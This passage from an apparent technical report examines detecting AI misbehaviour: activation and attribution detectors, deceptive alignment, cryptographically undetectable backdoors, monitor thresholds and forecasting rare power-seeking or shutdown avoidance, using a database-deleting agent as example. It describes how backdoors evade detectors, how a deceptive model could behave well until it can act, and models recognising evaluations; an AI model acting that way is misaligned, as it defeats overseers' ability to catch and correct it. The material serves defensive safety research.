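The online columns overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because they show whichever method turned out best for each task, and a company would have to choose a method before it had seen a catastrophe. Averaged over the methods, Llama's results were 0.494 for populations and 0.528 for sentiment, about the same as guessing.

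The right answer happened to be "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test answers looked very different from the trusted set. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but detectors on Mistral still worked despite it.

The poor detection results on Llama are more worrying, because Llama had learned the faulty rules for both populations and sentiment. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but still "unambiguously quirky". A model can therefore develop a fault that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect.

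The failures have a fairly simple statistical cause. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for the Alice-like and Bob-like names. The separation between the two groups is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance of the activations.

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's activations had less separation than Mistral's. The company can't compute S for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because it has no examples to calculate μ_B from.

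Detectors based on activations tended to fail on the same tasks, so running several of them together may not be much safer than running one. Across tasks and layers, the results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues also tried a different kind of evidence, an estimate of how much the answer would change if parts of the network took their average values. The correlation was then only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of evidence didn't improve the results.

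EleutherAI concludes that these techniques may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. It gave the work a lower priority and planned to return to it if it found a significantly new approach.

### Disturbing the model to see what an answer depends on

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether trusted examples can account for a new output, rather than comparing activations. This approach is closer in spirit to Christiano's.

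The method changes the model's parameters slightly, about a thousand times for a language model, and records how each change affects the model's *loss* on each output. The loss is low when the model assigns an output a high probability. A change that disrupts how the database agent reads a backup's contents should affect all its normal answers about backups together, but it might hardly affect an answer based only on the file's name. The score is the average correlation between the new output's losses and those of the trusted outputs, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

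In theory, this should work because a hidden fault has to leave normal answers undisturbed, or ordinary tests would reveal it. The fault should therefore depend mostly on parameter changes that barely affect normal answers. In real networks, these changes are only partly separate from the ones that do affect normal answers.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, bad behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. One model gave a hateful reply whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. On this model, the new method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Another model had been trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. On that model, the new method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.660. However, the model had not been trained to hide the backdoor from the new method, so we don't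 know how well the method would work against an attacker who trained a model to evade it.

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition problems. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the score used all the test examples together. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition under harder conditions, so this result doesn't show that the new method would succeed where they failed, such as on Llama's population questions.

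A few bad examples in the trusted set do limited damage. In one image experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. It took an average of 26 seconds per example on Llama 3.1 8B with one high-end processor, while activation-based scores took about 0.1 seconds on a smaller model. Checking one output in each of a million daily episodes would require about 300 processors. If the company checked only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, it would need two or three, assuming one action per episode. The agent would still have to wait for the result, and the whole PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Keenan and colleagues recommend using the method alongside activation-based detectors rather than replacing them.

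### When the new solution is a good one

A better detector of unusual processes would also be better at detecting unusual processes that are harmless. In Christiano's example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the defence and the tampering are both new, so an accurate detector would flag both.

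This is a serious problem for a company that wants its agent to be creative. Suppose the agent moves a customer's records using a faster method that doesn't appear in any trusted episode. The detector would correctly flag the method as new, but blocking it could deny the customer a better service and leave the job half finished.

One of Christiano's replies is that an AI that had to achieve its results in familiar ways could still be very useful. It might find plans that no human could understand but that still keep the diamond on camera by keeping it in the vault. He also suggests that, for some uses, it may be enough to flag every new situation and have people examine it more closely. The database company could do this if new methods were rare and its reviewers could tell a good one from a bad one. If one episode in a thousand used a new method, the reviewers would have a thousand to judge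 each day.

His most ambitious reply uses two sensors. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate and also appears on camera. When a clever defence works, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. When a thief fakes both readings, the readings match because of the thief's plan rather than the diamond. The detector should therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings.

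To achieve this, Christiano adds a condition to the earlier test. In the new case, a sub-explanation must account for each sensor's reading separately, while explaining as little as possible of why the two sensors agree. With the clever defence, a sub-explanation can account for the readings only by including the defence's effect on the diamond. It must also include the link from the diamond to both sensors, because that link explains nearly all the agreement in the trusted set. This explains the agreement in the new case, so the case passes. With the thief, a sub-explanation can include the tampering with each sensor but leave out the thief's role in making them agree. The agreement remains unexplained, so the alarm sounds.

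It is unclear how often good solutions would cause false alarms. Matolcsi imagines an AI that uses its own swarm of tiny robots to defend the diamond from another swarm, and doubts that any rule could treat this as normal while still flagging tampering. He expects a false alarm whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expect false alarms only in stranger situations. They cannot settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

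He also describes a later ARC proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half the actions from an honest plan to protect the diamond may let a thief succeed, but the cameras will all show that the diamond is gone. If the plan was to fake the cameras, removing half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. A detector could therefore try removing different actions and look for predictions that contradict each other.

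Matolcsi has several doubts about this. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion possible subsets, although a good search might not need to check them all. The AI could hire people to do the tampering, so that removing actions stops the whole scheme instead of leaving it half done. A thief might also attack the cameras. An honest AI that defended every camera would then look guilty, because removing half of its actions would leave some cameras showing the truth and others showing a fake.

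The two-sensor test and the fragility test both look for faked evidence. An agent that deletes a database and its only backup doesn't need to fake anything, because the loss is permanent by the time anyone looks. For such actions, the company still has to decide how much novelty to allow before a person steps in.

### When the motive never changes

The hardest case for this approach may be a model that deliberately behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. Christiano hopes that the harmful behaviour would have a different explanation from its earlier good behaviour. During training, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only because its beliefs vary. In deployment, its answers also vary because it sometimes decides to lie. A detector might notice this new source of variation even if the same parts of the network are involved in both.

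Matolcsi objects that such a model might do everything for the same reason. It behaves well in training and later betrays its developers because both help it gain power. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include the pursuit of power, the betrayal looks normal. With a narrower definition, the detector may flag many harmless new situations. The model may also have committed small acts of sabotage during training that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted set already contains milder versions of the betrayal.

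The disagreement is about how finely to describe a reason, and the experiments with quirky models and backdoors can't resolve it. Researchers trained those models to respond differently to particular names or triggers, without giving them a long-term goal that would explain both responses.

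## What can be proved about catching one bad input

Nobody has yet defined "the usual reason" for a model's output precisely enough to prove when a detector based on it would work. Backdoors are easier to define, because there is an original model to compare with. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe a game between an attacker who plants a bad behaviour and a defender who must recognise the one input that triggers it, and work out how well the best possible defender can do.

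### The game

Each function in the game returns yes or no. For the database company, the input might be everything the agent knows about a request, and the output might be whether the agent deletes a table. Both players know the class of possible functions, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, the *trigger*.
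3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender can read the function it receives and run it on any number of random inputs, but it never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender's *confidence* is its chance of being right against the best attacker, which is 50% if it guesses.

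The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not win. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ only on that input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one the attacker had picked.

The attacker must also commit to f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one secret code. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an f that accepts it and an f* that accepts some other random code, which removes a backdoor rather than adding one. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both they would receive a function with a random secret code and an unrelated input that the function rejects.

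### VC dimension

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The earlier rule "delete only if the backup is less than h hours old" has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of h allows deletion for an older backup and refuses it for a newer one. Rules of the form "allow deletion if the backup is between g and h hours old" can produce all four combinations of allowing and refusing for two backups. With three backups, they can't allow deletion for the newest and oldest while refusing it for the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

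A class with a high VC dimension helps the attacker, who can change the answer to one input and leave many others alone.

### The best possible defence

If the VC dimension is d and the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". With a VC dimension of one million and ε of one in a billion, dε is 0.001, so the defender fails about once in a thousand games. The constants in the proof put the failure rate between 0.05% and 1.5%.

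A simple attack prevents any defender from doing better than the lower figure. The attacker takes a million inputs for which the class can produce any pattern of answers, gives nearly all of them a probability of one in a billion each, and sets every answer by coin toss. The trigger is one of these rare inputs in about one game in a thousand. The defender then has to guess, because reversing one answer gives another equally likely pattern.

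The defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered, and rejects the input if the actual answer differs. The defender has to learn from a function that may be altered, but nearly all of that function's answers are still the original ones. The defender collects m − 1 random examples and uses a learning method that mispredicts the answer to a new random input at most d/m of the time.

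More examples improve the prediction, but they also make the sample more likely to contain an altered answer. The defender therefore uses about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps that chance at 20% or less. It repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so a few wrong predictions don't change the result. The trigger must be random here too, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that the learning method gets wrong.

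For the database company, each prediction uses 200 million examples and is wrong at most 0.5% of the time if none of them is altered. By the proof's estimate, about 1,400 such predictions must vote to bring the risk of altered examples swaying the majority below one in a thousand. That requires 280 billion examples, or about 770 years of the company's traffic.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation. The defender draws one random function from the class, with a strong preference for functions close to the one it received, and compares the two functions' answers. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, about seven here. They think this method is more promising for real models, because a company could approximate it by randomly varying the existing model's parameters instead of training new models.

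Even a failure rate of one in a thousand could mean 1,000 false alarms a day for the database company.

### A network with a trillion parameters

The VC dimension d of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. For a network with a trillion parameters, ε therefore has to be far below one in a trillion. For the defender to fail only about once in a thousand games, ε has to be about one in 10¹⁵. At a million episodes a day, a behaviour that rare would appear in ordinary traffic about once every 2.7 million years. If the fault affected one episode in a million, dε would be a million and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than chance.

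ARC argues that ε is probably small for any bad behaviour that survives training. Assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a behaviour that occurred much more often than once in d inputs would appear many times in the data, and training would remove it. But a behaviour that occurs once in ten trillion inputs could easily survive. For a model with a trillion parameters, dε would then be 0.1, which is still too large for the proof to guarantee anything better than guessing.

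These figures are probably too pessimistic, because neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires. The defence relies on learning, so it would need fewer examples too. The theorem also allows for the worst function and distribution an attacker could choose, so we can infer little from it about how well the defence would work on a typical network.

### Defenders with limited computing time

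The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but a realistic defender needs an *efficient* method, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, and the defence is then efficient too.

For more complicated functions, even having the trigger may not help the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express almost anything a neural network can. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker replaces the key with one that gives the right output on every other input, and hard-codes a wrong output for the trigger. The attacker then scrambles the circuit using *indistinguishability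 obfuscation*, so that nobody can find the change in a reasonable time.

The original and altered circuits disagree on only one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible.

Some simple functions, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends at an answer, called a leaf. If every input is equally likely, a random input reaches a given leaf 17 questions down only about once in 131,000 times. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore has to put the altered answer on a deep leaf, unless the original leaf was already deep.

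The defender therefore only has to count the questions. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a 1% limit on errors, the defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more different questions. At most 1% of ordinary inputs go that deep, because each leaf at that depth accounts for less than 0.001% of inputs and there are at most 1,000 such leaves. The guarantee requires ε to be below one in ten billion. Checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once, which is much faster than learning the tree.

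Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. Such defences are hard to extend to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every component of this formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a detector that looked for rare combinations at individual components would find nothing.

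### Inspecting a model without the bad input

A company might prefer to find a backdoor before deployment, when it has the model but no suspicious input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can find some backdoors, even with access to all the weights and training data. Their attacker follows the normal training procedure but hides a secret pattern in the supposedly random numbers used to build the network. Adding the secret to any input then reverses the answer. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

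More recent work extends this to larger networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers image models, including vision transformers, under similar assumptions. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hide a backdoor in a class of deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would barely help to detect it. But their backdoor has a different function, which is to let its owner find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. It also requires the network to have a fixed random first layer, which most language models don't have.

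Having the bad input can make detection much easier. In another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, only inputs that carry a valid digital signature trigger the backdoor. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key, so a defender who searches for a trigger won't find one. But a defender who has a signed input and can read the model can run the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also propose averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralizes backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but an attacker who can make larger changes can get around it.

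*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct the answer to a given input without deciding whether the input is a trigger. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few secret pairs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each question looks random, so it is unlikely to hit a secret pair, and a majority vote over several attempts makes an error even less likely. This works even if the attacker chooses x and y. However, the task needs a mathematical structure that allows it to be split up this way, and there is no obvious way to split up a request to delete a database.

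An external filter that runs much faster than the model it protects faces another limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that some models will obey harmful prompts that no such filter can recognise. The attacker hides the instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

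### From planted triggers to a model's own misbehaviour

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that leads f* to misbehave.

The random trigger is the weakest part of this analogy. The game draws the trigger from the same distribution as every other input. A deceptive model would instead choose when to act by reasoning about its situation, perhaps after noticing signs that training had ended, and those signs might never appear in the training data.

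The voting defence might also fail because it trains new models on the suspect model's ordinary answers. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it might do so again, and the new models would then give the same answer as the old one on the trigger. ARC doubts that other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model would avoid this problem, since a general strategy of pursuing a hidden goal might look simpler than a long list of good habits.

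The game can also exclude honest mistakes. When a technician swapped two database labels, the agent did what any well-behaved version of it would have done, so there was no better original function whose answer the defender could have predicted.

A separately trained reference model might help with some of these problems. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the small model that many services already run to speed up a large one. The small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. The large model usually rejects more of the proposals when a backdoor changes its behaviour.

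The difference between two models' token probabilities runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the backdoor shifts the large model by a, and the small model normally differs from the large one by b, the expected acceptance rate falls by at least a − 2b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it falls by at least 50 percentage points. An attacker can avoid this drop only by weakening the backdoor. But if a is 0.9 and b is 0.45 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee any drop.

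The method worked well on four types of planted backdoor in models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, its main guarantee requires a small model without the backdoor. A company worried about tampering by a supplier can obtain one, but two models with similar training might share a fault that nobody planted. Detectors based on activations also do well on planted backdoors, with AUROCs above 0.99 in some tests, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that these results may not carry over to other models.

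Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit, although trained networks are hard to understand even without such obfuscation. The company can also observe the training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily identify the trigger, so ARC suggests studying games in which the defender sees how the attacker built the function.

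*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about detecting backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers with a large value in one secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, four language models learned to recognise new ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

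But the defender needs examples of triggers. Searching the model for triggers worked when a trigger had a few phrases, but usually failed when it required ten. The database company would have no examples before its first irrecoverable deletion, and a model's own misbehaviour might not follow a rule that such a search could find.

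## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring missed catastrophes

The database company has millions of normal episodes, so it can easily measure how many of them a given threshold would stop. Because catastrophes are so rare, this number limits the choice of threshold more than anything else.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 0.1% of normal episodes and catches 90% of catastrophes. Out of a million episodes a day, about 1,000 normal ones set off the alarm. The day's one catastrophe adds 0.9 real alarms on average. If π is the share of episodes that are catastrophic, D is the share of those that the detector catches and F is its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

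πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Here that comes to 0.09%, or about one alarm in 1,100. Catching every catastrophe would raise it only to 0.1%, because nearly all alarms come from normal episodes. Lowering F helps much more, as the table shows for a detector that still catches 90% of catastrophes.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.009% |
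| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 47% |

One person could properly investigate ten alarms a day, so for an agent that runs one million episodes a day, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 episodes is a reasonable target. Even at that rate, eleven alarms in twelve are false. The target is stricter if the detector scores every action separately. With 100 actions in each episode, the agent takes 100 million actions a day, so limiting false alarms to ten a day requires a rate of one in ten million actions.

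*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same calculation for computer break-ins. The *base-rate fallacy* is ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson argued in the first version of his paper, from 1999, that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance, "contrary to what has previously been thought". In Axelsson's example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins affect about twenty of them. If a detector catches all twenty and falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real, but that share falls to about 2% if it falsely flags one in 1,000. The database company's catastrophes are twenty times rarer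 than the break-in records, so it would need a false-alarm rate of one in two million to reach 66%.

Axelsson worried most that the people answering alarms would stop trusting them. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators do so well before half of the alarms are false, but nobody had tested this with computer security staff.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an experienced database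 administrator would probably do better. But for that administrator, only one alarm in 1,100 would be real, which is much rarer than one in a single session.

### What the AUROC leaves out

Papers on anomaly detection usually report an AUROC, which says very little about performance at such a low false-positive rate. Suppose normal scores follow the usual bell curve, and catastrophic scores follow the same curve with its mean raised by d. The difference between a random catastrophic score and a random normal one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

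AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

An AUROC of 0.85, roughly what the best online detectors averaged on the quirky version of Mistral, corresponds to d = 1.47. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 puts the threshold at 4.26. The average catastrophe scores 2.8 standard deviations below that, so only about 0.3% of catastrophes score above it. The company would stop about one of the 365 deletions attempted each year.

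| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 54% |

To catch 90% of catastrophes at one in 100,000, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99996.

The AUROC is misleading here because it averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below one in 100,000 make up only a 100,000th of that range, so the detector's performance there changes the AUROC by at most 0.00001.

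The AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A detector might score half of all catastrophes above every normal episode but do no better than chance on the other half. Its AUROC would be 0.75, yet it would catch at least 50% of catastrophes at any false-positive rate, more than the 16% caught by an ordinary detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

The 0.3% figure depends on the two curves having the same width. If the scores for catastrophic actions have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a detector with the same AUROC of 0.85 catches about 17% of them at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. So the company can't work out the detection rate from the AUROC alone, and has to measure it at the threshold it plans to use.

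### Weighing false alarms against misses

The limit of ten alarms a day is based on reviewers' time. The company could instead choose its threshold by comparing costs. Suppose a ten-minute review costs 5 dollars, at 30 dollars an hour, and an irrecoverable deletion costs a million dollars. A review is then worth paying for if the episode has more than a 5-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, which is five times the base rate.

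For the detector with an AUROC of 0.85, this is true of every score above 1.83. With the threshold set there, the detector flags 36% of catastrophes, along with about 33,600 normal episodes a day. Reviewing every flagged episode would take 700 people working eight hours each. The reviews would cost 168,000 dollars a day and prevent about 358,000 dollars of damage, so the company would save money.

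However, this assumes that reviewers recognise every catastrophe they see. If they recognised only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would prevent about $49,000 of damage a day and the company would lose money. The company would do better with a threshold of about 3.2, which leaves about 700 alarms a day, but the detector and the reviewers together would then stop only about one catastrophe in 175.

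Companies that run such detectors make similar choices. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When setting the threshold, the team weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because they wanted the probe to flag almost no ordinary requests.

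These weights can still make a missed attack count far more than a false alarm, because they apply to rates and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in a million were an attack, the weights would make a missed attack count 100,000 times as much as a false alarm. At the same attack rate, the database company's figures of 5 dollars per false alarm and a million dollars per missed attack would give the false-positive rate five times the weight of the miss rate.

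### Calibrating the threshold on normal episodes

The threshold of 4.26 came from a bell curve. Conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the reference scores, don't require a bell curve, but with n normal episodes the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). An alarm threshold of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 normal episodes. With exactly that many, the alarm sounds only if a new episode scores higher than all of them.

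The reason this works is simple. Suppose the new episode is normal, and the n + 1 episodes are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new episode is then equally likely to have any rank from first to last, so its chance of having the highest score is 1/(n + 1), whatever shape the scores follow. (This ignores ties, which only make false alarms rarer.)

Episodes drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. In practical terms, someone who saw all the episodes in a shuffled pile should have no way of telling which one is new. There are several ways for the company to get this wrong:

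- It might calibrate on the same episodes it used to build the detector. These tend to score lower than new ones because the detector has already adapted to them, and the alarm then sounds too often. As *ConfHit* (2026) notes in its summary of the method, the training of the score has to be independent of the calibration data.
- Its staff might remove odd but harmless episodes while cleaning the reference set. Odd but harmless new episodes would then cause false alarms.
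- It might take most of its reference episodes from a few large customers. An episode from a new customer would then stand out even if nothing was wrong with it.
- It might keep an old threshold after the agent or the customers' requests have changed.

The effect can be very large. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on very long ones, most of which were computer code. One probe, which they tried but didn't select, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones.

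A catastrophe in the reference set can make the alarm threshold too high. If one episode in a million is catastrophic, a set of 100,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing one. If the threshold is the highest score in the set and the catastrophic episode has that score, the alarm sounds only for episodes that score higher and may miss similar catastrophes.

The false-positive rate is also guaranteed only on average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* describes the guarantee as *marginal*, meaning that the average is taken over all the reference sets the company might have collected. But the company collects one set and uses it every day. If that set happens to contain no very high scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as the company keeps using it. With a set of 99,999 episodes, there is a 5% chance that the true false-positive rate is more than three times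 the intended one, which would mean over 30 false alarms a day instead of 10.

A larger reference set solves most of this. With ten million episodes, which the company collects in ten days, it can set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score and be 95% confident of averaging no more than about 12 false alarms a day. The same paper derives limits of this kind that hold at every threshold at once, so the company can choose its threshold after looking at the scores.

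### Testing for misses

Calibration doesn't measure how many catastrophes the company's detector would miss. A detector that scored every episode at random would have exactly the promised false-positive rate, but would catch only one catastrophe in 100,000.

The percentage of episodes without an alarm that are safe is also an unhelpful measure, because it looks excellent even with no detector. With no detector, it is 99.9999%, and a database is lost every day. A detector that catches 90% of catastrophes raises it only to 99.99999%, although it reduces the losses to one database every ten days.

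To measure the miss rate, the company has to stage catastrophes. It could set up copies of customers' databases, have the agent delete the copies and their backups in various ways, and count how many of these episodes raise no alarm.

Suppose it stages n catastrophes and the detector catches all of them. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

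p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians often call this the *rule of three*. With 300 staged catastrophes and no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%. At one catastrophe a day, a 1% miss rate still means three or four lost databases a year. The company would need about 1,100 trials without a miss to show that it should expect at most one lost database a year. One miss in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

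As with nearly identical jobs, near-copies of one staged catastrophe are not independent. If the 300 staged catastrophes are ten small variations on each of thirty scenarios, they count as closer to thirty independent trials than to 300, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

The bound also applies only to catastrophes like those the company staged. If one real catastrophe in five is of a kind that nobody thought of, and the detector misses all of these, the overall miss rate is at least 20%, however well the tests went. The company could easily leave the swapped database labels out of its tests, because anyone who thought of that accident would probably have checked the labels instead of staging it.

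An agent may also behave differently in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that these results should be weighed together with signs that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation. This matters particularly for detectors that read activations, because an agent that recognises a staged deletion may have different activations from one that is deleting real data.

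### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test

So far, the base rate of one catastrophe in a million episodes has been an assumption. The company would like to estimate this rate before deployment, but it can't learn much from a few thousand test requests with no deletions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same request can produce many good results and one bad one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad result the request's *elicitation probability*. Even if a test produces no bad results, some requests have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones show what to expect from a larger number of requests.

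Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large n the logarithm of Q follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ∝ n^(−c),

where c is a constant. The method estimates the curve from the ten riskiest requests in the test and extends it to larger numbers.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in a deletion, and the tenth riskiest has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. So going from the riskiest request in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 cuts the number of zeros in the odds from six to four, or by a third. If every further factor of ten also cuts the zeros by a third, one request in 10,000 should have a risk of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million about 6.5%. Over a day's million requests, the forecast risks add up to slightly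 more than one expected deletion. Yet if the company ran each of its 1,000 test requests once, it would have only about a 1-in-6,000 chance of seeing a deletion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared these with the riskiest request in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

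The method's estimates were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, gave estimates that were too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to deploy an unsafe agent.

A second experiment is closer to the database agent. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led the model to seek power or avoid being switched off. They forecast how many sets would make the model prefer the bad answer, using only test samples in which none did. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

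An error of that size matters a lot to a company deciding how many reviewers to hire. If the true rate is between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, the agent could cause anywhere from ten catastrophes a day to one every ten days. But without a forecast, the company would know only that 1,000 clean tests put the rate below about 0.3%.

The experiments covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so forecasting from 1,000 requests to a million is about the furthest Jones and colleagues tried. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same distribution, whereas customers often find new uses for an agent after its release. The method also needs accurate probabilities for very unlikely results. The researchers could often calculate these directly because they had chosen one exact sentence as the bad output. An agent can delete a database with many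 different commands, so the company would have to run each risky request many times to estimate the probability.

*Low-probability estimation*, which ARC studies, is about even rarer behaviour. ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is a random input, M is the model, and C equals 1 if the output has the unwanted property. With n random inputs and a probability far below 1/n, the count is nearly always zero. It therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The paper works on a simple version of the problem, in which the unwanted output is one particular token.

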